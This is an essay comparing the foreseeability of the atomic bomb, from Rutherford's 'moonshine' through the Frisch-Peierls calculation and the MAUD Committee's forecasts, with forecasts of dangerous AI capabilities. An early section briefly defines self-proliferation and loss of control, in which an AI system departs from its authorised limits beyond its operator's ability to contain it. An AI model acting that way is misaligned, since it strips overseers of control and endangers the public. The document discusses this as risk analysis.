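# The foreseeability of the atomic bomb and of dangerous AI capabilities

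## Background: fission, Bohr's proposal and the objection from certainty

An atomic bomb gets its explosive energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. The United States, with British help, built the first ones during the Second World War in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. In 1944, about a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to open talks on controlling the new weapon. They turned him down. People who want governments to prepare for dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) now cite Bohr as a precedent. Critics reply that the bomb rested on known physics and that forecasts of dangerous AI do not.

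### How the bomb works

Fission splits a nucleus into two lighter ones. In uranium, it happens when the nucleus absorbs a neutron, one of the two kinds of particle that make up nuclei. Together, the fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. One kilogram of the right kind of uranium could in theory release as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, according to *Designing the bomb*, an account from the Los Alamos laboratory, where the weapon's designers worked.

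Each fission also releases two or three neutrons. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself in what physicists call a chain reaction. A chain reaction can power a reactor if it is held steady, or explode if it is left to multiply. *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Gosling, 2010), explains that an explosion requires fast neutrons. A reaction that depends on slowed neutrons takes so long that the metal blows itself apart before much of it has split.

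Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238, but of the two isotopes only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, so a uranium bomb needs uranium-235 in nearly pure form.

A neutron that meets a nucleus may split it, lodge in it or bounce off, and the odds depend on the isotope and the neutron's speed. Physicists express the odds of each outcome as an area called the cross-section, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). *Designing the bomb* compares this to a fairground game in which a woolly doll presents one square foot to the thrower and only half the direct hits knock it over. The doll's cross-section is one square foot for a hit and half a square foot for a knockdown.

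In a small lump of uranium-235, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the reaction sustains itself. It depends on the shape, density and purity of the metal and on the cross-sections, so nobody could be confident of the figure until someone had measured the cross-sections. Above the critical mass, no fuse is necessary because a stray neutron will always start the reaction within a fraction of a second. One way to build a bomb is therefore to keep two smaller pieces apart until the bomb is used, then fire one into the other.

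Obtaining the uranium-235 was the hard part, because the two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions and separating them has to exploit a difference in mass of about one per cent. Gosling reports that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The wartime plants pushed a corrosive uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, or bent beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this work took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

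Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 captures a neutron in a reactor, it decays by stages into plutonium, which splits even more readily than uranium-235. Chemists can extract plutonium from the surrounding uranium because it is a different element. But reactor-made plutonium gives off so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start too early if one piece were fired at another. The designers had to squeeze it with a surrounding shell of explosives, a method they called implosion.

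### Bohr and the events of 1938 to 1945

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, two refugee physicists in Britain made the first worked-out case for a bomb. Frisch and Peierls (1940) argued from published data and a rough calculation that a small amount of pure uranium-235 would make a "super-bomb". The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. Its members started out more sceptical than not, but in July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) judged the bomb practicable and likely to decide the war.

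Bohr knew nothing of this work. He had produced the first modern model of the atom in 1913, and his institute in Copenhagen had sheltered physicists who fled Germany. In 1939 he carried the news of fission to the United States and worked out that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. Then he went home, and the German occupation cut him off. In late September 1943 he escaped to Sweden in a small boat, and three weeks later the British flew him to England in the bomb bay of an unarmed aircraft. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, told the story in a 1964 lecture, which appears in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023).

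In England Bohr learned how far the project had come, and he soon joined it. He expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He therefore asked Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet government before the bomb was ready, while the three powers were still allies. He wanted an agreement under which every country would open its laboratories and factories to the others in return for common security. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) made the main passages of his memoranda public. When he made the proposal, he did not want to announce anything to the world, as Oppenheimer emphasized. Yet Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

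| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is practicable |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Autumn 1943 | Bohr escapes to Britain and learns of the project |
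| 22 May 1944 | Bohr writes to Churchill after an unhappy meeting |
| 3 July 1944 | Bohr dates his memorandum to Roosevelt, who receives him in August |
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill reject what they take to be his proposal |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists explode a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, the first test |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
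| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

### Dangerous capabilities in AI

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category of this kind that covers weapons development, cyber-offence, manipulation and self-proliferation, in which a system spreads copies of itself. The harm may come from people who misuse the system, from a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended, or from a malfunction.

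Dangerous AI capabilities include helping people make biological weapons, hacking on a large scale, and acting beyond human control. An AI system might enable untrained people to make a known biological weapon, or help experts devise a new one. A system able to act beyond human control could cause what specialists call loss of control. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes this as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or contain the results.

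Dangerous AI capabilities come in degrees. The help a model gives with a weapon can grow from slight to decisive over several generations, whereas a lump of uranium either sustains a chain reaction or does not, and the first test of a bomb happens at a definite time. The phrase "before it exists" is therefore less definite for AI than it was for Bohr.

### The lead-time argument and the objection from certainty

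The thought that a government must act before a weapon exists is older than Bohr's appeal. Frisch and Peierls used it in 1940 as a reason to build. Separating the uranium would take months at best, they wrote, so Britain could not wait to start until it knew that Germany had a bomb. Bohr's case for control had a similar shape. In the debate about AI, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the same side in a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: it disputes the idea that governments should not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Set out in steps, the lead-time argument runs:

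1. A technology that does not yet exist may cause mass harm if it arrives.
2. The controls that would prevent the harm take a long time to negotiate and put in place.
3. Once somebody has the technology, or rivals are far along in a race for it, agreement on those controls becomes impossible or much harder.
4. Governments should therefore prepare the controls before the technology exists.

The objection from certainty is a reply to the use of Bohr as a precedent for this:

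1. Bohr could argue for early control of the bomb because he knew that the bomb was coming.
2. Nobody has comparable knowledge that dangerous AI capabilities are coming.
3. A case for early control requires such knowledge.
4. Bohr's example therefore gives no support to early control of AI.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for AI from the attempts to control nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951. It raises a related but milder objection, about how visible the dangers are. The comparison fails in one respect, it notes, because the danger of a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to understand, while the accident risks of AI are subtler, rely more on theory and can sound far-fetched.

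Other doubts about the comparison are unrelated to certainty. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that private firms in many countries develop AI, that its peaceful and harmful uses cannot be clearly separated, and that nobody can recall a model once it has been openly released. Someone could accept all three points and still be quite sure that dangerous capabilities are coming.

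### Five questions inside "foreseeable"

The statement that Bohr "knew the bomb was coming" combines several claims about what he knew. A person who foresees a technology may have an answer to any of five questions about it, and may reach those answers at different times.

| Question | For the bomb | For a dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible in principle? | Can uranium-235 sustain a fast chain reaction? | Can any AI system guide a novice through making a pathogen? |
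| Is it practicable? | Will a country at war pay for isotope separation on an industrial scale? | Can a developer train such a system with the chips, data and money it can get? |
| When will it come? | Before the war ends, or after? | With the next model, or decades from now? |
| What will it do? | How large is the explosion, and how will states respond to it? | How many people could it harm once defenders have adapted? |
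| Can rivals follow? | How soon can the Soviet Union build one? | How soon can other firms, other states or private persons have the same thing? |

Each answer requires different evidence. Measurements on a speck of uranium can settle whether a chain reaction is possible, but not whether a government will pay for the factories. Even complete factory plans would not show what a foreign government was doing.

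When Bohr left the United States in 1939, he understood fission as well as anyone alive, but according to Oppenheimer he did not expect an explosive use of it any time soon, because uranium-235 was so hard to separate. Bohr (1944) wrote in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* that physicists everywhere had grasped the principles before the war, but that it had been far from certain that building a bomb lay within human resources. Seeing the work in progress changed his mind about whether it was practicable.

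People can also foresee what a technology would do before they know how to make it work. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because he saw its military use. He understood roughly what such a reaction would do five years before anyone found a nucleus that could sustain one.

Dates were even harder to predict. In Gosling's chronology, the project's chances of success went from doubtful to probable only between the summer of 1944 and the spring of 1945, so Bohr wrote to Roosevelt near the start of that change. The size of the bomb's effect was also uncertain. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question on reaching Los Alamos was whether the bomb would really be big enough. The MAUD Committee had correctly judged that a bomb was practicable, but it expected about an eighth of the force that the Hiroshima bomb delivered.

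The people who knew the physics best had little evidence about what rival countries were doing. Frisch and Peierls reasoned that Germany might well be building a bomb, since all the theoretical data were in print, but also that perhaps nobody there had thought of it. Germany had a uranium project from 1939, but it never got beyond the laboratory, and the Allies did not find that out until late in the war. Ord counts five major powers that tried to make the bomb during the war. Only the United States, with Britain as its junior partner, had one by the end, and the Soviet Union followed four years later.

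## Whether a bomb was possible: from Rutherford's denial to the Frisch–Peierls calculation

Physicists took about forty years to work out whether the laws of nature allow an atomic bomb. They argued about it in public for most of that time, and until 1939 neither side had the evidence to prove the other wrong.

### Energy with no way to release it

The argument began with radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in uranium in 1896. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Nothing outside was heating the radium, so this large amount of heat had to come from within its atoms. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked on radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, wrote that year that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting only for a suitable detonator. *Nuclear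 Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the press received the discovery of fission, credits him with the first public warning that the new science might be dangerous.

Soddy also saw the obstacle, which was that a radioactive atom breaks up alone, whereas each molecule that breaks up in a chemical explosive sets off its neighbours. Rutherford agreed with him about the amount of energy, and wrote in his 1904 textbook that anyone who could control the rate of decay could get an enormous amount of energy from a small quantity of matter. But ten years later he told the US National Academy of Sciences that every attempt to change the rate had failed, and that the atomic bombs in a recent novel by H. G. Wells did not look at all promising.

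Over the next two decades scientists learned more about how much energy atoms held but almost nothing about how to release it. F. W. Aston measured atomic masses precisely enough to show that four hydrogen atoms weigh more than the one helium atom they could form. In 1922 he looked forward to the day when someone would release that difference as energy. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote the same year that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it, but some time after travel to the moon.

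Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, used Aston's data to argue the opposite. He said that only the heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these make up less than one per cent of all matter. He also trusted the creator to have made the world foolproof. Badash and colleagues point out that he ignored the fusion of light nuclei, which Aston had in mind, and that even one per cent of the earth's accessible crust is a very large amount.

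Rutherford also found reassurance in the Earth's age. In 1922 he told a friend not to worry, because if atoms could explode in this way, it would have happened long ago. Otto Frisch reasoned similarly in early 1939, when a colleague in Copenhagen first suggested to him that fission might lead to a chain reaction. Uranium ore lies in the ground without exploding, so Frisch concluded that fission must release too few neutrons. The argument is good for anything that forms naturally, but it doesn't apply to pure uranium-235, which is not found in the ground and whose critical mass Frisch was calculating a year later.

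### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 Rutherford was running the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where his colleague James Chadwick identified the neutron. Within a few months, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, also at the Cavendish, built a machine that fired protons, the positively charged particles in nuclei, at lithium and split it into pairs of helium nuclei. Newspapers predicted boundless energy and the end of manual labour. In September 1933, at the British Association's annual meeting, Rutherford replied that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine.

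Calculations supported Rutherford's view. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts (the usual unit of energy for single particles), much more than the proton had brought in. But nuclei repel protons and are very small targets, and Rutherford later put the success rate at about one proton in a hundred million. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electron volts, the lowest figure he mentioned, a hundred million of them would carry two trillion electron volts, more than 100,000 times the energy released by the single success. The true balance was worse, because protons that slow split nuclei even less often.

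Accounts differ on how much Rutherford meant to rule out. The *New York Times* version, which Badash and colleagues quote, covers only "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the meeting in the journal *Nature*, has no such limit and describes hopes of power from transmutation as "the merest moonshine". The London *Times* also gave his reason, which was that on average nobody could expect to obtain energy in this way. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes that passage and defends the remark as perfectly reasonable because Rutherford was discussing proton beams. He was right about proton beams, but if he meant to rule out every possible method, he had no evidence for it.

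Rutherford probably knew the difference. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might some day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that the neutron opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity with little energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford foresaw a dreadful weapon and played down the prospect to postpone it. The approach to Hankey fits that theory, although Badash and colleagues allow that it may have been idle chatter. The letter of 1922 fits less well, because Rutherford had little reason to mislead an old friend in private.

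Other physicists were also divided. When the Associated Press asked physicists about atomic energy in 1933, I. I. Rabi of Columbia University agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, called releasing it "purely a matter of marksmanship" and meant to keep trying. By 1936 Bohr thought that the more physicists learned, the more remote practical atomic energy looked. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau made the most accurate remark in 1934. Charged particles seemed hopeless to him, but he said that if somebody found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

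### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard had the same idea in London the year before, after reading about Rutherford's speech. The first scheme he took to the Cavendish still used charged particles. Helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium and produce more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely either step succeeded. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

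Neutrons were more promising because nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one neutron would become two, then four, then eight. Szilard applied for a patent on a neutron chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty so that nobody would publish it.

Szilard lacked only an element that could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked suitable because the published mass of helium was slightly wrong. Neither beryllium nor indium worked, and in the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. About a month later, after learning of fission, he cabled London to disregard the letter.

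*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, correctly describes the chain reaction as the key idea behind atomic bombs. But in 1933 the idea was only that a bomb might be possible if a certain kind of element existed. Szilard had no evidence that it did, and the elements he proposed were the wrong ones. A physicist who declined to fund work on the idea in 1934 was not being foolish. The idea did give Szilard a head start, because he understood what fission might lead to as soon as he heard of it.

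### The surprise of fission

By then, physicists had been splitting uranium for more than four years without knowing it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected several new kinds of radioactivity, which seemed to come from elements heavier than uranium. Over the next few years, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify the sources of as many as sixteen kinds of radioactivity and attributed ten to new heavy elements. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a substance they had taken for radium was barium, whose atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium atoms. They had no doubt about their chemistry, but they wrote that the conclusion went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

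Their former colleague Lise Meitner had fled from Germany to Sweden, where her nephew Frisch was visiting her for Christmas. Together they worked out that the nucleus had behaved rather like a drop of liquid. The neutron sets it wobbling, it stretches, and the positive charges at the two ends push each other apart until it splits in two. They estimated that each split releases 200 million electron volts. The most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts per atom, and ordinary radioactive decay releases several million.

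Badash and colleagues conclude that no one had anticipated fission. In forty years of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei give off nothing larger than a helium nucleus, and they did not believe that a large piece could break away. The optimists shared this assumption and based their hopes on making known processes more efficient. The German chemist Ida Noddack was a partial exception. In a 1934 criticism of Fermi's results, she suggested that uranium might be breaking into several large fragments, but nobody followed this up. The people who predicted atomic weapons were therefore right, but they did not foresee the process that would make such weapons possible. Rutherford's conclusion proved less accurate than theirs, even though he understood the known processes much better.

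Expert opinion then changed quickly. When Robert Oppenheimer heard the news in Berkeley, he argued on theoretical grounds that fission was impossible. A few hours later his colleague Luis Alvarez showed him the electrical pulses from the fragments. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. Experiments in Paris and New York that March and April found between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission (the correct figure is about 2.5), so a chain reaction could occur if enough of these neutrons split other nuclei.

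### Disagreement in 1939

Physicists still disagreed about a bomb after the discovery, and they debated it openly when the American Physical Society met in Washington at the end of April 1939. Bohr maintained that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory, but he did not believe anyone could separate enough of it. Wendell Furry of Harvard thought a lump a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but he considered this very unlikely to happen. According to Badash and colleagues, the physicists there agreed that nobody was going to blow up the world but disagreed about whether a bomb was a practical possibility.

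Opinion was just as mixed elsewhere. In Moscow, Igor Tamm reportedly told his students that a bomb could now destroy a city to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. In Berlin, Siegfried Flügge published a calculation in June in which the outcome was "an exceedingly violent explosion". In London, the physicist George Thomson thought there was an even chance of an atomic power source and a far smaller chance of an explosive, but he wanted the British government to look into both. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not think anyone could make a bomb. Badash and colleagues find that most nuclear physicists regarded the matter as a job for the next generation.

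One difficulty was that nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate in May 1939. Reed's paper *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* gives his result as about 40 metric tons (44 short tons) of uranium oxide, or 12 metric tons (13 short tons) if a surrounding layer of other material sent escaping neutrons back. Szilard had written to a colleague in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat. The letter to Roosevelt that he drafted in August for Albert Einstein to sign describes a bomb that arrives by ship and destroys a port.

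Perrin's estimate of 40 tons was for ordinary uranium, which cannot sustain a fast chain reaction in any quantity. Frisch and Peierls explain that this is because collisions slow too many of the neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them. But anyone who took Perrin's figure as a guide to size would have concluded that an atomic bomb would be too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and so no use in the war.

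### The Frisch–Peierls calculation

Rudolf Peierls, a German theorist at the University of Birmingham, improved on Perrin's method that summer. He sent his paper to a Cambridge journal in June 1939, and Reed's *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* calls it the first detailed analysis of the physics of critical mass. Peierls hesitated to publish it because he did not want to draw attention to such a delicate subject. He went ahead once he was convinced that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction, and that a bomb would therefore require large-scale isotope separation, which seemed improbable. The paper contained a formula but no numbers, because physicists had only rough values for the quantities in the formula.

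Frisch moved to Birmingham that summer. Around February 1940, he asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235 (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Nobody else seems to have pursued the question seriously, probably because separating the isotope on that scale looked absurd. Frisch and Peierls put rough values into Peierls's formula.

The calculation works by comparing two lengths. One is the radius of a sphere of uranium-235. The other is the mean free path, the average distance that a neutron travels in the metal before it hits a nucleus. If the sphere is much smaller than the mean free path, most neutrons escape without hitting anything. The critical radius is the size at which fission produces new neutrons exactly as fast as the surface loses them. Frisch and Peierls give their inputs and results, from which anyone can reconstruct the steps:

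1. They took the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre. A cubic centimetre then contains n = 3.8 × 10²² nuclei.
2. They assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus causes fission, and they took the fission cross-section σ to be 10 barns, or 10⁻²³ square centimetres.
3. The mean free path is 1/(nσ), which comes to 2.6 centimetres.
4. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission and no scattering (collisions in which the neutron merely bounces off), Peierls's formula makes the critical radius 0.8 times the mean free path. That is 2.1 centimetres.
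5. A sphere of this radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and a mass of about 600 grams.

Frisch and Peierls suggested about one kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb. In the part of their memorandum for non-physicists, they gave the critical size as about a pound.

Frisch and Peierls's argument about speed was as important as their estimate of the critical mass. They used figures to explain why a bomb needed fast neutrons. In a mixture of uranium and water, which several people had already tried, the reaction would stop within about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the bomb would be hardly better than ordinary high explosive. In pure uranium-235, a fast neutron would need only a few thousand-millionths of a second to cause the next fission, and much of the energy would be released before the metal had time to move.

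### Why the answer was 77 times too small

The modern value for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, and Reed attributes the error to the fission cross-section. The formula shows how one wrong input could do so much damage. The critical radius is proportional to the mean free path, so it varies as 1/(density × cross-section). The mass of a sphere is proportional to its density times the cube of its radius. Together these give:

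critical mass ∝ density × 1/(density × cross-section)³ = 1/(density² × cross-section³)

The critical mass is inversely proportional to the cube of the cross-section. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section for uranium-235 roughly eight times the measured value for the relevant fast neutrons, which is about 1.2 barns. That error alone would have made their estimate of the critical mass about 500 times too small, but their other errors mostly raised it.

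| Change to the calculation | Effect on the mass | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| None: the memorandum's own figures | | 0.6 kg |
| Fission cross-section of about 1.2 barns instead of 10 | multiplies it by 500 to 600 | over 300 kg |
| Density of about 19 instead of 15 | reduces it by rather more than a third | about 200 kg |
| Scattering included, and slightly more neutrons per fission | divides it by more than 4 | about 46 kg |

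Scattering reduces the critical mass because a neutron that bounces off nuclei takes a zigzag path, so it spends longer in the metal and has more chances to cause a fission before it reaches the surface. With the right cross-section and density, Frisch and Peierls's method would have given a critical mass about four times too large, mostly because they left out scattering and partly because of the number of neutrons per fission they assumed.

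Other physicists soon suspected that 600 grams was too low. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the later estimates, which at first ranged very widely. Nobody in Germany settled the matter, and Werner Heisenberg mentioned figures from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016).

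| Date | Source of the estimate | Material | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | Ordinary uranium oxide | 40 metric tons, or 12 with a surrounding layer |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Pure uranium-235 | 0.6 kg |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | Uranium-235 | 2 to 100 kg |
| March 1943 | Los Alamos | Uranium-235 | about 60 kg |
| Today | Modern data | Pure uranium-235 | about 46 kg |

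Better mathematics, as well as better data, contributed a good deal to the 1943 figure. In his lectures to new arrivals at Los Alamos, Robert Serber showed that a more exact theory of how neutrons spread through the metal lowered the estimate from 200 kilograms to 60.

The memorandum's conclusion survived all these corrections because it required only that the critical mass be small enough for an aircraft to carry and for a factory to produce during the war. An aircraft can easily carry 46 kilograms, but producing that much would take far longer than Frisch and Peierls had expected. They reckoned that 100,000 separating tubes would yield 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams takes six days and 46 kilograms takes about fifteen months. This made the project much harder, as they had warned it would be if the critical size exceeded their estimate, but not hopeless.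 A critical mass of several tons would have made it hopeless, because the same plant would have had to run for more than a century.

### The dispute over the 10 barns

Physicists still disagree about whether the 10-barn figure was defensible. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls it a conjecture and far too high, but "not unreasonable at the time". *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (*European Physical Journal H*, 2026) is much more critical. According to its reconstruction, Frisch invented a fission cross-section twenty times larger than the one known in 1940 and ignored a scattering cross-section that physicists already knew to be large. Putting those two assumptions into Peierls's approximate solution gives the ratio of 0.8 between critical radius and mean free path.

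A value twenty times smaller than 10 barns would be half a barn. But Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that nobody had yet tested uranium-235 with fast neutrons, so any figure measured by then must have come from ordinary uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of the metal, so even if its cross-section were 10 barns, it would have added only about 0.07 barns to the average, which is easy to miss in a total of half a barn. Bohr had also given strong reasons to expect that uranium-235 splits much more readily than uranium-238. On this evidence both verdicts are partly right, because the measurements neither contradicted nor supported 10 barns. The complaint about scattering is harder to answer.

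Frisch and Peierls reached the correct conclusion partly by luck. If they had cautiously put half a barn into their formula and changed nothing else, they would have got a critical mass 8,000 times larger, or nearly five tons. They might then have wrongly agreed with almost everyone else that a bomb was impracticable.

### What "grounded in physics" means

The memorandum is nevertheless a good example of a forecast grounded in physics. It relied on a known mechanism, since experiments had shown that neutrons split uranium and that fission releases more than one new neutron. It used a formula to calculate the critical mass from a few quantities that a laboratory could measure on small samples, long before anybody built a bomb.

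The earlier predictions lacked at least one of these. Soddy had good measurements of the energy available but no mechanism for releasing it quickly. Szilard understood in 1934 how a chain reaction would grow, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. Rutherford's denial had a basis in physics for proton beams, because he knew how often protons hit nuclei and how much energy each hit released. It had no such basis for undiscovered reactions, which people also took it to cover.

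A forecast can meet this standard and still be badly wrong about a number. Frisch and Peierls wrote that they were "fairly confident" of a critical size of roughly a pound, about a hundredth of the true figure. But they also told the government that the critical size was the only uncertainty, that their estimate rested on unconfirmed theoretical ideas, and that separating a small amount of uranium would settle the point. They asked the government to do this at once, and proposed cheaper experiments that could strengthen or weaken the case in the meantime.

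Doubt about whether a bomb was possible continued after the memorandum. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction of any kind. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the project, quotes an assessment of experiments from the spring of 1940 which found the possibility of a chain reaction "not definitely proven" and even further from being disproven. In the view of Badash and colleagues, confidence that no law of nature was likely to prevent a bomb came from Fermi's reactor of December 1942.

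The memorandum's claims about cost and time had much less support. Frisch and Peierls wrote that the expense was "certainly not prohibitive", but admitted in the same sentence that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate it. Their guess that the separation would take months at best was no better supported. They could not derive either claim from what they knew about neutrons, and no measurement on a small sample could have tested them.

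## Whether it was practicable: cost, date and power, 1941 to 1945

The MAUD Committee first met in April 1940 and spent fifteen months turning Frisch and Peierls's guesses about cost and time into estimates, using laboratory work on isotope separation and advice from industrial engineers. It correctly concluded that a determined country could build an atomic bomb, but its estimates of the cost, the date and the size of the explosion were wrong, sometimes by a very large factor, and it thought that Britain could build the bomb.

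### What the MAUD Committee forecast

The committee's members had begun as sceptics, but by July 1941 they expected a bomb containing 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235 to do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. For comparison, they described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. They estimated that a plant costing about £5 million would produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, after consulting an engineer at another firm, thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

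The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a lump below the critical mass will not explode. It thought its estimate of the critical size might still be wrong, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion. It was more confident about isotope separation, calling the principle "certain" and saying that putting it into practice did not look "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering".

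The committee chose gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Lighter molecules get through slightly more easily, but one pass hardly changes the mixture. The committee proposed to build and test a 20-stage model before spending any really large sums. Smyth reports an American estimate from the end of 1941 that one type of full-sized plant would need about 5,000 stages and many acres of barrier. A later chapter of his account, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, adds that the first stage might have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that came out at the top.

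So the date depended on engineering that no one had yet done. The committee acknowledged this by making the date conditional on there being no major difficulty "of an entirely unforeseen character", but it did not tell ministers how likely such a difficulty was.

The physicist Patrick Blackett thought the conclusion was plainly wrong, and he circulated memoranda arguing that Britain could not possibly build the weapon in wartime. His objection was about factories and manpower, not the physics of the bomb. The historian Graham Farmelo, in a lecture at Oxford, says that Blackett was right and that his colleagues overruled him.

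### How the forecasts compare with the outcome

Ord compared the committee's forecasts with the American results. He found that the plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much as the committee had expected, and that the running cost per bomb was about 70 times the forecast. But some of the figures he attributes to the committee differ from those in the report's general statement, so his ratios are worth recalculating.

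Ord writes that the £5 million plant ($20 million at the wartime exchange rate) would make ten bombs a year. The general statement gives three a month, or 36 a year. His factor of 40 still holds after this correction if the plants are compared by weight of uranium produced. At the end of the war the American plants were producing enough for one 64-kilogram bomb every two months. That is about a kilogram a day, which is what the committee's plant was supposed to produce. The Americans had paid at least $870 million for that output.

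The forecast was much further off when measured by the number of bombs. The committee expected a kilogram a day to make three bombs a month, but in practice that amount made one every two months. Enough plant to make one bomb a year therefore cost about 260 times the forecast.

The factor of 70 for running costs falls to about 12 when calculated per kilogram of uranium because, as Ord notes, each American bomb contained nearly six times as much uranium as the committee had planned for. Even the lower figure slightly overstates the committee's error, since Ord divides all the plants' operating costs up to the end of 1945, including the difficult start-up months, by only three bombs. The forecast he uses, $1.4 million a bomb, is not in the general statement. It may come from the technical second part, which covers the separation plant and its costs, according to AIP's physics archive entry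 *Report by MAUD Committee on the use of uranium for a bomb*.

Ord also gives the committee's predicted explosion as 3,600 tons of TNT, twice the 1,800 tons in the general statement. The lower figure probably measures damage and the higher one energy. Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* traces the damage estimate to a calculation by the physicist G. I. Taylor, who concluded that an atomic bomb would be roughly half as effective at producing blast as ordinary explosive with the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 13,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT. That is seven or eight times 1,800 tons, but if Ord's figure is the predicted energy, the committee's prediction was too low by a factor of about four. Most of this error came from the amount of uranium in the bomb.

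The Americans had the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in July 1945, about nineteen months later than the committee had forecast. They were also spending on a scale the committee had not foreseen.

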